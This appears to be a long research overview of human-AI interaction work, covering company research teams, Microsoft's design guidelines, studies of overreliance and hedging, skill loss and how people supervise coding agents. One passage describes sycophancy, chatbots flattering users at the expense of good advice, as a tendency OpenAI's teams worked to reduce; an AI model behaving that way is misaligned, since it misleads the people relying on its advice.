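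Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute on 11 March 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. The Institute brought together Societal Impacts, Economic Research and the Frontier Red Team under Clark, who became Head of Public Benefit. It started with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

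In May the Institute published its research agenda, *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*. The questions closest to Societal Impacts include whether people's critical thinking weakens as they defer to AI, what happens to a population's beliefs when many people consult the same few models, and which interfaces would leave people more in charge. Anthropic (2026) promised that the Institute would shape the company's decisions, and expected its work to become an important input to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose task is to keep Anthropic acting for humanity's long-term benefit. The agenda gives two examples of such influence, neither of which concerns how Claude talks to users: publishing data that the company might otherwise keep private, and changing how it releases technology after an analysis of cyber threats.

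Anthropic's descriptions of its Societal Impacts team also changed during the year. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Research* described a technical team that explored how people use AI and worked closely with Policy and Safeguards. By November, Anthropic said the team measures Claude's effects on people and turns its findings into changes to Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements. The team's members had asked for roughly this role a year earlier. If the company keeps to this description, one natural recipient of the findings is the Alignment team, which also develops the persona that Claude presents to users, according to Anthropic's *Alignment*.

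On 1 December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* listed Societal Impacts and Economics as separate teams. Economics grew partly out of Societal Impacts, since the study Amodei proposed became the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude across places and occupations. Anthropic's *Economics* gives policymakers and the public as the team's main audience.

The Economics team has also studied its own employer. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, AI agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many instead built tools to see what agents were doing and monitored them as they ran, which the researchers call "meta-work". These findings bear directly on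 human oversight, and an outsider would have struggled to get the records.

The study also found that individual employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. The tools may not have caused the increase, since people may adopt a tool when they have the most work to do. Anthropic's staff are also not typical, because they make the product and have strong reasons to use it. The company also published a less flattering result, that junior posts had become a smaller share of its technical hiring.

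Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and a co-author of the study, wants the team's work to affect the product as well. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reported in September that his team was exploring whether the company could steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them. He said he did not know whether this was possible. Anthropic had already hired Zoë Hitzig, who previously studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, to connect the economic research to model training.

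### OpenAI's scattered teams

OpenAI has spread this work across safety, training and product teams. None of the teams described here has "human-AI interaction" in its name, but the phrase has appeared in a job title. An OpenAI advertisement online in 2024 was for a *Research Scientist, Human-AI Interaction* in the Human Data Team, which works with human trainers to gather data for training and testing models. A second, undated advertisement, for a *Research Engineer, Human-Centered AI*, covers new forms of human-AI interaction together with scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too extensive or difficult to check directly. That is close to the research that Irving and Askell called for in 2019, when they worked at OpenAI.

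OpenAI's Trustworthy AI team may be the closest equivalent to Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, although Field wrote in December 2025 that Societal Impacts had no direct counterpart at OpenAI or Meta. OpenAI's *Researcher, Trustworthy AI*, also undated, places the team inside Safety Systems, the group responsible for making models safe to release. Its subjects include how the public could have a say in a model's values and what happens when people treat an AI system as if it were human. The two teams' remits overlap, but Trustworthy AI exists to inform decisions, whereas Ganguli described his job as finding inconvenient truths and telling the public as well as Anthropic's leaders.

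OpenAI has moved the researchers who shape ChatGPT's personality closer to model training. Its Model Behavior team, which had about 14 researchers, worked on the personality of OpenAI's models and on reducing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of good advice (TechCrunch, *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*, 2025). In August 2025, staff learned from a memo that the team would join the much larger Post Training group and report to its lead, Max Schwarzer (TechBriefly, *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training*, 2025). The Model Behavior team's founder, Joanne Jang, left the team to start OAI Labs, a research team that would invent and prototype new ways for people to work with AI.

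The merger put researchers who might notice ChatGPT flattering people in the same group as those who could train it to stop. But that group also has to make models that people enjoy using, and flattery can help with that. In June 2026 OpenAI was recruiting a personality researcher for its Agent Post-Training team. In the advertisement, OpenAI asked for someone who could look at user feedback and explain why one answer feels thoughtful, natural and useful and another does not.

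Other researchers work inside or beside product teams. OpenAI's job advertisement *Quantitative UX Researcher* (March 2026) describes a small team that studies users and informs important product decisions. OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Scientist* describes a team in the Consumer Devices group developing systems that remember their users and adapt to them over time. A third advertisement, *Human-AI Collaboration Lead*, was for someone to observe people at their ordinary work and recommend how OpenAI should build and deploy its models.

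In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised its safety work. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported for Engadget that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over from Johannes Heidecke, the departing head of Safety Systems. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, had also left, as had the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, after less than a year. In early October the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relaying other media in *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), reported that Robinson, the head of the safety transparency team, had resigned.

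These departures make it harder for a researcher to know who will act on a finding, though they do not show that the research has stopped. Anthropic has a milder form of the same weakness, because in 2025 its Societal Impacts team reached the leadership mainly through Ganguli.

### How the forms compare

The companies' arrangements fall roughly into four types: a separate research group, an advisory body, a team inside safety, and a team inside product or training. The researcher with the question about blood pressure tablets would fare rather differently in each.

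A researcher in a separate group like Societal Impacts could use Anthropic Insights to estimate how often people who mention one drug also mention another. According to Field, Ganguli valued this kind of access, which he could not have had at a university. But if a conversation mentions only one drug, the researcher cannot tell whether the user takes only one. She would have to ask, as a group like Morris's can ask the participants in a study. McCain complained more generally that researchers using Clio see only conversations and have to guess at the effects on society. Ganguli said in 2025 that the team planned to add more surveys and interviews.

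If she worked with an advisory body, she would be more likely to study her colleagues. She could find out why several product teams had failed to ask about other drugs, and write advice that every team in the company could use, though any team could ignore it.

A researcher on a product or training team could get a problem fixed most directly, because she might persuade the person at the next desk to change the training data. But her employer would also expect her to spend her time on the current product, so she could easily keep postponing a question about how people's habits change over two years until after the next release.

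A team inside safety should in principle be able to delay a release, but whether it can in practice depends on whom it reports to. OpenAI's reorganisation led to a public argument about this. According to The Next Web, the company reasoned that safety staff who sit within research take part in decisions about a model from the start, instead of checking it just before launch. Critics replied that a safety team under research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product.

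Microsoft's experience supports OpenAI on the first point. Its researchers repeatedly found that late advice is more expensive to act on, and a model that never asks about other drugs is probably easier to correct during training than in the week of its launch. The critics are right about a different situation, in which the researcher discovers in that final week that a new model has stopped asking. Early involvement no longer helps her, and she needs a manager who can stop the launch and has nothing to lose by doing so. A company could have both interaction researchers inside the training team and a separate group that can refuse a release, although this would cost more and the two would sometimes disagree.

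The forms differ less clearly in what they publish. PAIR and the HAX team have both released papers and free tools, most of which help other people build products. A harder test of a team's freedom to publish is whether it can release results that embarrass the company. When Ganguli was recruiting Saffron Huang and Kunal Handa, who both had offers from graduate schools, their main worry was that academics might be freer to publish such results. He told them that in his experience the team could publish them too, and the spam study is one example. However, Anthropic still has to approve the team's work, and its public relations staff stayed with Field throughout the visit that the profile draws on. Only people inside Anthropic know whether it has held back other embarrassing results.

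## Design guidelines and how they were tested

Most product teams cannot run a study for every message and button, so researchers condense what they know into design guidelines. Microsoft published 18 of them for AI products in 2019, when typical AI products were music recommenders, route planners and voice assistants. Microsoft still recommends them, although chatbots and agents differ a good deal from the products its researchers used to test the guidelines.

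### From 168 candidates to 18

Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, collected 168 candidate rules from companies' own guidance, public articles and research papers. Three of the researchers sorted these into 35 concepts. The team then discarded concepts that were too vague to design for (such as "build trust"), too specific to one kind of product (such as making clear that a bot is not human) or not particular to AI, which left 20.

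Eleven team members spent an hour inspecting AI products of their choice, 13 in all, for places where a product followed or broke the rules. They adapted heuristic evaluation, a cheap alternative to user testing in which experts check an interface against a list of rules. The team dropped some rules because nobody could see them applied in an interface. One was to be especially conservative at the beginning, which matters to the people building the model but is hard to spot by inspection. After merging some of the remaining rules and splitting others, the team had 18.

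The main test involved 49 people who worked in HCI or were studying it, most of them at one large software company. Each inspected one feature of a popular product, such as the importance filter in an email service. The test covered 20 products, two of them made by Microsoft, in ten categories. The participants reported 313 cases in which a product followed a guideline, 277 in which it broke one, and 106 in which they thought the guideline did not apply. They often wanted to know why a product had done something and could not find out. They also disagreed about bias. One saw no way for a navigation app to be biased, while another pointed out that such an app assumed every walker was healthy.

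The researchers then reworded nine guidelines that people had found confusing. Eleven more experts preferred the new wording for all but one, though five still had trouble distinguishing what a system can do from how well it can do it.

This process showed that trained people could mostly understand the guidelines and recognise them in real products, but not that following the guidelines made users better off. The 277 violations came from some of the most popular products in the United States, so a product could evidently break a guideline and still be popular.

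### An email assistant, before and after

Amershi and colleagues grouped the guidelines by when they apply. Eight of the 18 correspond to principles in a 1999 paper by Horvitz, who was also on the team.

- At first: make clear what the system can do, and how well.
- During use: time its actions to suit what the user is doing, show information that is relevant at that moment, follow social norms, and avoid reinforcing social biases.
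- When the system is wrong: make it easy to call up, to dismiss and to correct; do less, or ask, when unsure what the user wants; and make clear why it acted as it did.
- Over time: remember recent interactions, learn from the user's behaviour, change cautiously, invite specific feedback, show how the user's actions will affect what the system does later, provide overall settings, and announce changes.

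Suppose the woman with the blood pressure tablets uses an assistant that sorts her email into "Important" and "Other" and drafts replies. A good design would make clear what the assistant can do by telling her that it sorts messages and drafts replies but never sends or deletes anything itself, rather than greeting her with a promise to help her stay on top of her inbox.

During use, the poor design shows a notification whenever a message arrives, and the better one holds notifications back while the user is in a meeting or writing. Designers following the guideline on timing have to work out for themselves which moments are suitable. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of email drafting, cites research on interruptions in which natural breaks in a task were a better guide to timing than urgency.

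The assistant wrongly files a message from her pharmacy under "Other". In the poor design, she cannot find out why. One of the 2019 testers found this fault in a real email service. In the better design, she can click on the message and learn that the assistant moved it because she had not opened the pharmacy's last five emails.

Later, an update changes how the assistant sorts. The poor design gives her no notice, while the better one shows her what has changed, so she knows to check "Other" for a while.

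All four improvements appear on the screen, but some depend on more than the design of the interface. Holding back notifications requires data about what the user is doing, and an accurate explanation requires a system whose developers can trace how it produced its output.

### Tools for applying the guidelines

Microsoft's HAX Toolkit includes a workbook that helps teams decide, early in planning, which guidelines to put first. It also includes the Playbook, which generates failure scenarios to test.

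Teams also struggled to choose among the many ways to follow any one guideline. Microsoft's researchers therefore studied hundreds of examples from everyday products and turned the common solutions into design patterns. One pattern in Microsoft's *HAX Design Library* is a short introductory text that makes clear what a system can do. The library includes examples of this from Copilot, the company's AI assistant, in Word and PowerPoint.

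Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* cautions against treating its 18 guidelines as a simple checklist, because designers will sometimes have to trade one off against another. For instance, an email assistant that learns from everything a user does may suit her better, but its designers will find it harder to tell her what effect any one click will have.

Google's equivalent, PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook*, came out on 8 May 2019, during the conference for which Amershi and colleagues had written their paper. Its six chapters follow the development of a product, and each has a worksheet. Google later added design patterns, case studies and workshop materials. The Guidebook draws on the experience of more than a hundred Google employees, as well as outside experts and academic research, according to the OECD's catalogue entry *Google People + AI Guidebook*.

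*Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023) found that people used the Guidebook to solve design problems, but also to teach colleagues, talk to other departments and write internal guidance. They wanted more help earlier, with generating ideas and deciding what problem to solve. Early help matters because a team could build an email assistant that explains every decision but that nobody needs.

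### Whether following a guideline changes users' experience

In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) measured how ordinary users responded to each guideline. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, and two of those three had helped write the guidelines. The team described fictional products in short written scenarios because building every product twice would have been expensive.

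Researchers ran 18 surveys, one for each guideline. Each participant read about two products, Kelso and Ione, one of which followed the guideline and one of which broke it. Some read that both products worked well most of the time, and others that both worked well only sometimes. Participants rated each product and then chose between them.

Two surveys failed because the scenarios did not convey the intended difference. In the other 16 surveys, 904 of 1,043 people (87%) preferred the product that followed the guideline. For the guideline on explaining why the system did something, 64 of 65 people did. Support was weakest for showing contextually relevant information, at 40 of 66. In that survey, the product that followed the guideline defined acronyms the way the user's workplace used them, and some people said they would rather see every definition or keep their data private.

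Two of the surveys closely match the email assistant above. In one, 55 of 68 people preferred a program that held back notifications when the user was busy. Participants also felt more in control with it, even though the software was making the decision. Whether the program followed the guideline accounted for about 16% of the variation in their ratings of control. In the other survey, 61 of 68 preferred a program that announced changes to the way it sorted email.

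The 87% probably overstates the benefit in practice. Participants compared descriptions of two products side by side without using either. In several surveys, the better product differed only in having an extra button, and few people would turn down a button for dismissing unwanted suggestions. Preferences may also change with use, since a person who wants to hear about every update may be ignoring the notices a month later. Li and colleagues also found that the AI's stated performance mostly made little difference to the guidelines' effects, but they suspected that reading a sentence about mistakes didn't capture the frustration of experiencing them.

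People trusted the product more when the scenario mentioned that an explanation was available, even though it didn't give the explanation's contents. Li and colleagues warned that users might trust a system merely because it offers an explanation, however uninformative.

One of the failed surveys exposed a weakness in the original method: an expert can evidently find a guideline applied in an interface when the user has learned nothing from it. To show how well a product could do its job, the researchers had one version offer designs "you might like" and the other designs "you will like". Of 60 attentive participants, 22 could not tell the two apart, and another 20 noticed the wording but did not connect it with how well the product worked. In the 2019 test, a practitioner had rated similar wording in a music app, "we think you'll like", as a clear application of the same guideline.

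Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tried more explicit ways of setting expectations. They built a usable imitation of Outlook that looked for meeting requests in emails, much as Horvitz's LookOut had twenty years before, and highlighted them. They set its accuracy at 50%, when people typically expected about 75%.

The researchers recruited 400 people and kept the 325 who passed attention checks. Before handling 20 emails, participants saw a gauge of the assistant's accuracy, examples of its decisions, a slider for making it highlight more or fewer sentences, some combination of these, or nothing. The researchers also compared two versions of the assistant, each wrong about ten of the 20 emails. One version's errors were mostly missed requests, while the other's were mostly highlighted sentences that were not requests.

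Among people who used the version that missed requests, those who had seen one of the three aids rated their acceptance of the assistant at 5.23 out of 7 on average, against 4.56 for those who had seen none. The aids made no significant difference to acceptance with the other version, and they did not make people detectably faster or more accurate at the task. Setting expectations therefore made some people more content with an assistant that was wrong half the time, which is a benefit only if the assistant is worth using.

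Participants judged the version that highlighted too much to be about 13 percentage points more accurate than the other, though the two were equally accurate. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggested that users can ignore an unwanted highlight, but have to read more carefully and fill in the appointment by hand when the software misses a request. In Horvitz's terms, unwanted help caused these users very little trouble, so the software could reasonably offer it even when unsure.

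### What still applies to chatbots and agents

Several guidelines apply easily to chatbots. Users still need to be told about updates and to be able to correct mistakes. Some of the 2019 testers considered social norms and biases irrelevant to a route planner, but these matter more for a chatbot, which can talk about almost anything.

The two guidelines for first use fit chatbots less well, because they assume a product with a limited set of functions. An email assistant can list what it does, but a chatbot that accepts any text can only give examples. Kocielnik and colleagues could show a single accuracy figure because their assistant did only one job. A chatbot might be excellent at correcting the woman's grammar and unreliable about her tablets, and an average of the two would not help her judge either. Explanations also need more care, because a chatbot can produce a plausible one for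 almost any answer, including a wrong one.

An agent's mistakes can be harder to correct than those of software that only makes suggestions, where the fix may be to edit a draft. If an agent has already emailed the surgery to cancel a patient's prescription, she needs a way to undo the cancellation, or at least to discover it before her tablets run out. If she stops an agent halfway through a task, she also needs to know which steps it has completed.

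The original list of 20 guidelines had separate rules for telling the user when to take control and for falling back on a human. Amershi and colleagues found few examples of either in the products of the time, so they merged both into the guideline on what a system should do when it is unsure. This made sense for a music app, but designers of agents that can act on someone's behalf have good reason to separate them again.

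Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed something close to this in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026). They reviewed 106 papers published since 2019 and drew up 14 principles, grouped by the same four moments of use as the 2019 list. One is that users and agents should negotiate control as the task and its risks change, with the user always able to override the agent. For example, an email agent might file newsletters without asking but check with the user before replying to a doctor. Other principles go beyond the 2019 list, such as storing the user's goals and values as well as past actions, and establishing from the outset whether the agent is an assistant or a companion.

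Zhu and colleagues also advise putting consistency ahead of accuracy, because people can adapt to predictable errors but not to random ones. This works for email, where the woman will learn to look under "Other" if the agent always files the pharmacy's messages there. But she can adapt only to errors she recognises, and she would have no way to tell if the agent always misread the same drug interaction.

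In September 2026, Microsoft still advised teams to plan AI applications with its original 18 guidelines, on its web page *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*. Morris's 2025 agenda at Google DeepMind lists research areas rather than rules for designers.

Zhu and colleagues checked their principles by inspecting products themselves, much as Amershi and colleagues had at first, and applied the final set to nine agents. Inspection can show that an agent has a stop button, but it would take an experiment with users to find out whether people notice in time that they need to press it.

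## How far people rely on AI and whether they can check it

Researchers can measure overreliance as the share of a system's wrong answers that people accept, and underreliance as the share of its right answers that they reject. Someone who accepts every answer has an overreliance rate of 1 and an underreliance rate of 0. Interventions that lower one rate often raise the other, so a team that tracks only overreliance may make its users more careful without making them more accurate.

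### When more caution helps

Suppose the woman with the blood pressure tablets asks a chatbot whether she can take a particular painkiller with them, and the answer is either yes or no. The chatbot is right with probability *a*. She ends up with the right answer if the chatbot is right and she accepts what it tells her, or if it is wrong and she rejects it. Her accuracy with the chatbot's help is therefore:

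*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and its users reject 5% of its right answers and accept 70% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30, or 82%. The developer then adds a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes. Users now accept only 40% of the wrong answers, but they also reject 15% of the right ones. Their accuracy falls to 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 80%, the same as if they had accepted every answer.

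The warning fails because right answers outnumber wrong ones by four to one. To raise accuracy, it would have to lower *o* by more than four points for every point it added to *u*. For a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the ratio is 19 to one, so a general warning becomes harder to justify as models improve, unless it appears mainly when the model is wrong.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. In this example, the warning is worth having if accepting a wrong answer does more than one and a third times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true of questions about drugs, where doubting a correct answer often leads to nothing worse than a call to the pharmacist.

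The formula works only for questions with two possible answers. If there are four, a person who sensibly rejects the chatbot's answer may still choose another wrong one. Open-ended tasks need a different measure. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted plausible errors in a chatbot's replies and looked for them in participants' submitted work. Agreement with the chatbot can also be misleading, because a person might have reached the same answer alone, so a good experiment includes a group that works without AI.

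### Explanations and expressions of doubt

Early studies did not establish that showing people an AI system's reasons helps them catch its mistakes. People who saw explanations made better decisions than people working alone, but the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people and would have done better still on its own.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. The 1,626 participants, recruited online, either judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence in it. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

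On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, so the two complemented each other. Adding an explanation, in the form of highlighted words, gave 88%, which was not significantly different, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. Explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In the formula, *u* fell and *o* rose, and the effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations that one of the researchers wrote by hand did no better.

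The book reviews were a partial exception. Explanations improved people's accuracy on them by about 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes for themselves. Participants also learned after each item whether they had been right, whereas people who ask a chatbot about their medication usually don't get that feedback.

An AI system's answers can also include expressions of uncertainty. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), most of them at Microsoft, gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. One group had no AI. The rest saw answers based on what Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had given in July 2023, four of them right and four wrong. For some participants, the researchers began half of the answers, chosen at random, with a hedge that was either in the first person, such as "I'm not sure,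 but", or impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but".

People who saw only plain answers got 63.9% of the questions right, compared with 72.8% for those who saw first-person hedges. Those who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9%, an improvement that could have been due to chance. People with no AI did best, at 74.2%, but this system was wrong half the time, so the result is little evidence of how people would do with a better one.

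More worryingly, people who saw plain AI answers used other sources much less. They reported searching the internet for 19% of the questions, against about 93% for people without AI. On the questions the AI got wrong, they were right only 33% of the time, against 64.7% for people without AI. Many would evidently have found the right answer if the AI had not given them a wrong one.

Whether hedging would help with a better system depends on how much it helps people when the AI is wrong and how much it hurts them when the AI is right. In the group with first-person hedges, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. At those rates, hedges placed at random would stop helping once the system was right about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57%. These thresholds are rough, because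 the breakdown was exploratory and people might respond differently to a system that was usually right. Still, they suggest that a modern chatbot should express doubt selectively, which requires some ability to tell when it is likely to be wrong.

More detail about the AI's uncertainty does not necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people similar medical questions, again with half of the AI's answers wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw uncertain words shaded in red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

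Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, possibly because marking a few words as doubtful makes the rest look reliable. The diagram did not increase agreement, but people who saw it did less checking elsewhere, as if studying the diagram were a substitute. The single score made people less confident in their own answers. None of the three reliably made people more accurate.

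Links to sources have mixed effects too. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can increase trust even when they give the answer little support. One of Kim and colleagues' participants, for example, said they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

### Whether people do better with AI than without it

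A single experiment's findings depend heavily on the task, so *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared different kinds of score using Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individual scores vary. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

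People with AI did better than people alone (effect size *g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). So on average, using only the better of the two would have produced more accurate or higher-quality results.

The average combines cases where people were better than the AI, in which the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), with cases where the AI was better, in which adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which people had the same kind of AI assistance, with the same 73% accuracy, for different tasks. People identified 81% of bird pictures alone and 90% with AI. They recognised fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time alone, barely better than guessing. With AI they reached 69%, which was still worse than if they had accepted all its answers.

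The researchers suspect that people who know a task well are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain the difference. This would put the woman with the tablets at a disadvantage, because she is asking about something she does not know. She would probably do better with a good chatbot than by guessing, but she is poorly placed to improve on its answers.

Nearly all of these experiments predate widespread use of chatbots, and most involved choosing from a fixed set of options. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026, limited to generative AI and covering 1,955 results from 420 papers. They found much the same pattern: people with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experimenters had not tested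 the AI by itself.

AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they regard as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. Even so, two almost entirely separate sets of studies, on different kinds of AI, gave similar results.

In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Modern explanations may be better, or they may only persuade people to accept more of the AI's answers, which improves accuracy if most of those answers are right. Bansal and colleagues' finding is compatible with either possibility, because they deliberately used an AI that was no better than its users. To tell which is right, researchers would need to report separately how accurate people were when the AI was wrong.

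Results were also better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that such comparisons are exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. Dividing the work is still worth testing. For example, a pharmacist could ask a chatbot to list possible drug interactions and then decide which ones matter for her patient. She would then be doing the part she knows best, rather than approving a decision the chatbot had already made.

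### What happens to people's skills

People need knowledge to check an AI's work, and they acquire much of their knowledge by doing the work that AI can now do for them. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs mainly involve handling information, about their use of generative AI. The workers reported that thinking critically took less effort when they used it. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more.

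This does not establish that AI weakened anyone's judgement. People may trust AI most on easy tasks, which need little critical thought. Saving effort may also be harmless, or even the reason for using AI, on tasks such as reformatting a table.

People can also misjudge their own work. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) describes a trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which experienced programmers were about 19% slower with AI tools from early 2025 but believed they had been faster. Kim and colleagues found a similar gap in reports of checking. Their participants said they had used the AI's linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, but had clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the titles as using the sources.

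*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) measured learning directly. Judy Hanwen Shen did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where Alex Tamkin is a researcher. They asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. A randomly chosen half had an assistant that ran on GPT-4o and could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

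People who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI users did not finish significantly faster, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them alone. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so the effect is not confined to beginners, although InfoQ (2026) described the participants as mostly junior.

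Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and identified six patterns of use. People who handed over the coding were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Those who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%, almost as high as people without AI. Those who had the assistant generate code and then worked on understanding it scored 86%.

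These last comparisons are much weaker evidence than the trial itself. Only 26 people had the assistant, so each pattern of use included just a few of them, and they chose their own pattern. Someone who asks good conceptual questions may already be a stronger programmer. To find out whether the questions cause the learning, researchers would have to assign some people to ask them.

The trial also could not show what happens over months. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, and the researchers had told them to work as fast as possible, so they had little reason to stop and learn. A programmer who used Trio every week might catch up, or might keep delegating and fall further behind. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding. That makes the risk of falling behind harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show how much people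 would forget or relearn over a career.

Usage records cover longer periods, but they show only what people asked and produced, not what they could have done alone. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, calls this a gap between measuring the expertise people already have and measuring whether they are gaining more. She argues that nobody has shown that AI is eroding skills across a whole population, and that existing measurements could not detect it if it were. She proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to tests they take without AI, while varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback.

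### How people supervise agents

A chatbot user can at least read each answer before acting on it, but an agent may take dozens of steps before its user sees a result. The user can approve every step, watch and intervene when something looks wrong, or check only the finished work.

Anthropic studied how people make this choice in Claude Code, its programming agent. The agent usually works only briefly before stopping, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. But the very longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to the summary in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't fully explain it. People seem to have been letting the agent do more of what it could already do.

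Users also gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. New users let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%, according to the summary site jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent almost twice as often, as the newsletter Latent Space noted. People who approve every step can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt until they start letting the agent run. Experienced users may therefore have changed how they supervised the agent rather than simply supervising it less.

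Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's findings. Interventions could have fallen because the agent made fewer mistakes or because people noticed fewer of them. The higher success rate favours the first explanation, but counting interventions does not measure how many errors people missed.

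The Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab at Stanford University studied Claude conversations through Anthropic's own analysis tool and found that more than half involved handing Claude consequential tasks (Anthropic, 2026). The lab defined these as tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. Earlier research had led it to expect that people would keep such tasks for themselves. People handed them over most often when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions.

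The lab found that the user decided where the work was going in almost three out of four conversations, with Claude in a supporting role. Users also tended to rework what Claude produced rather than take it as it was. The lab also found that friction was common and often useful. When Claude misunderstood a request, people had to work out what they wanted, which tended to improve the result.

People can direct an AI's work without being able to check it. The SALT Lab found that even people who told Claude exactly what they wanted varied in how much they understood of what it produced. For example, someone drafting a letter to her landlord can make it shorter and more polite without noticing that it cites the wrong law. She would still look engaged in a record of the conversation, because she had revised the draft several times.

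### When output outgrows review

In an internal survey, Anthropic employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work, but most felt able to "fully delegate" no more than 20%. They closely checked the rest, especially when the stakes were high. By August 2026, there was too much to check this way. Wilmers and colleagues found that reading everything would take even non-technical staff half their week.

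*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, by 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer got accepted.

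The firm met its target after ten months. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. AI probably did not cause all of this increase. By comparing developers with others at the firm in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that adopting and using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The typical change also got bigger, so developers had not inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

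The quality measures did not worsen. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. One could reasonably conclude from these results that people had kept up with the extra work, or that the work no longer needed so much checking.

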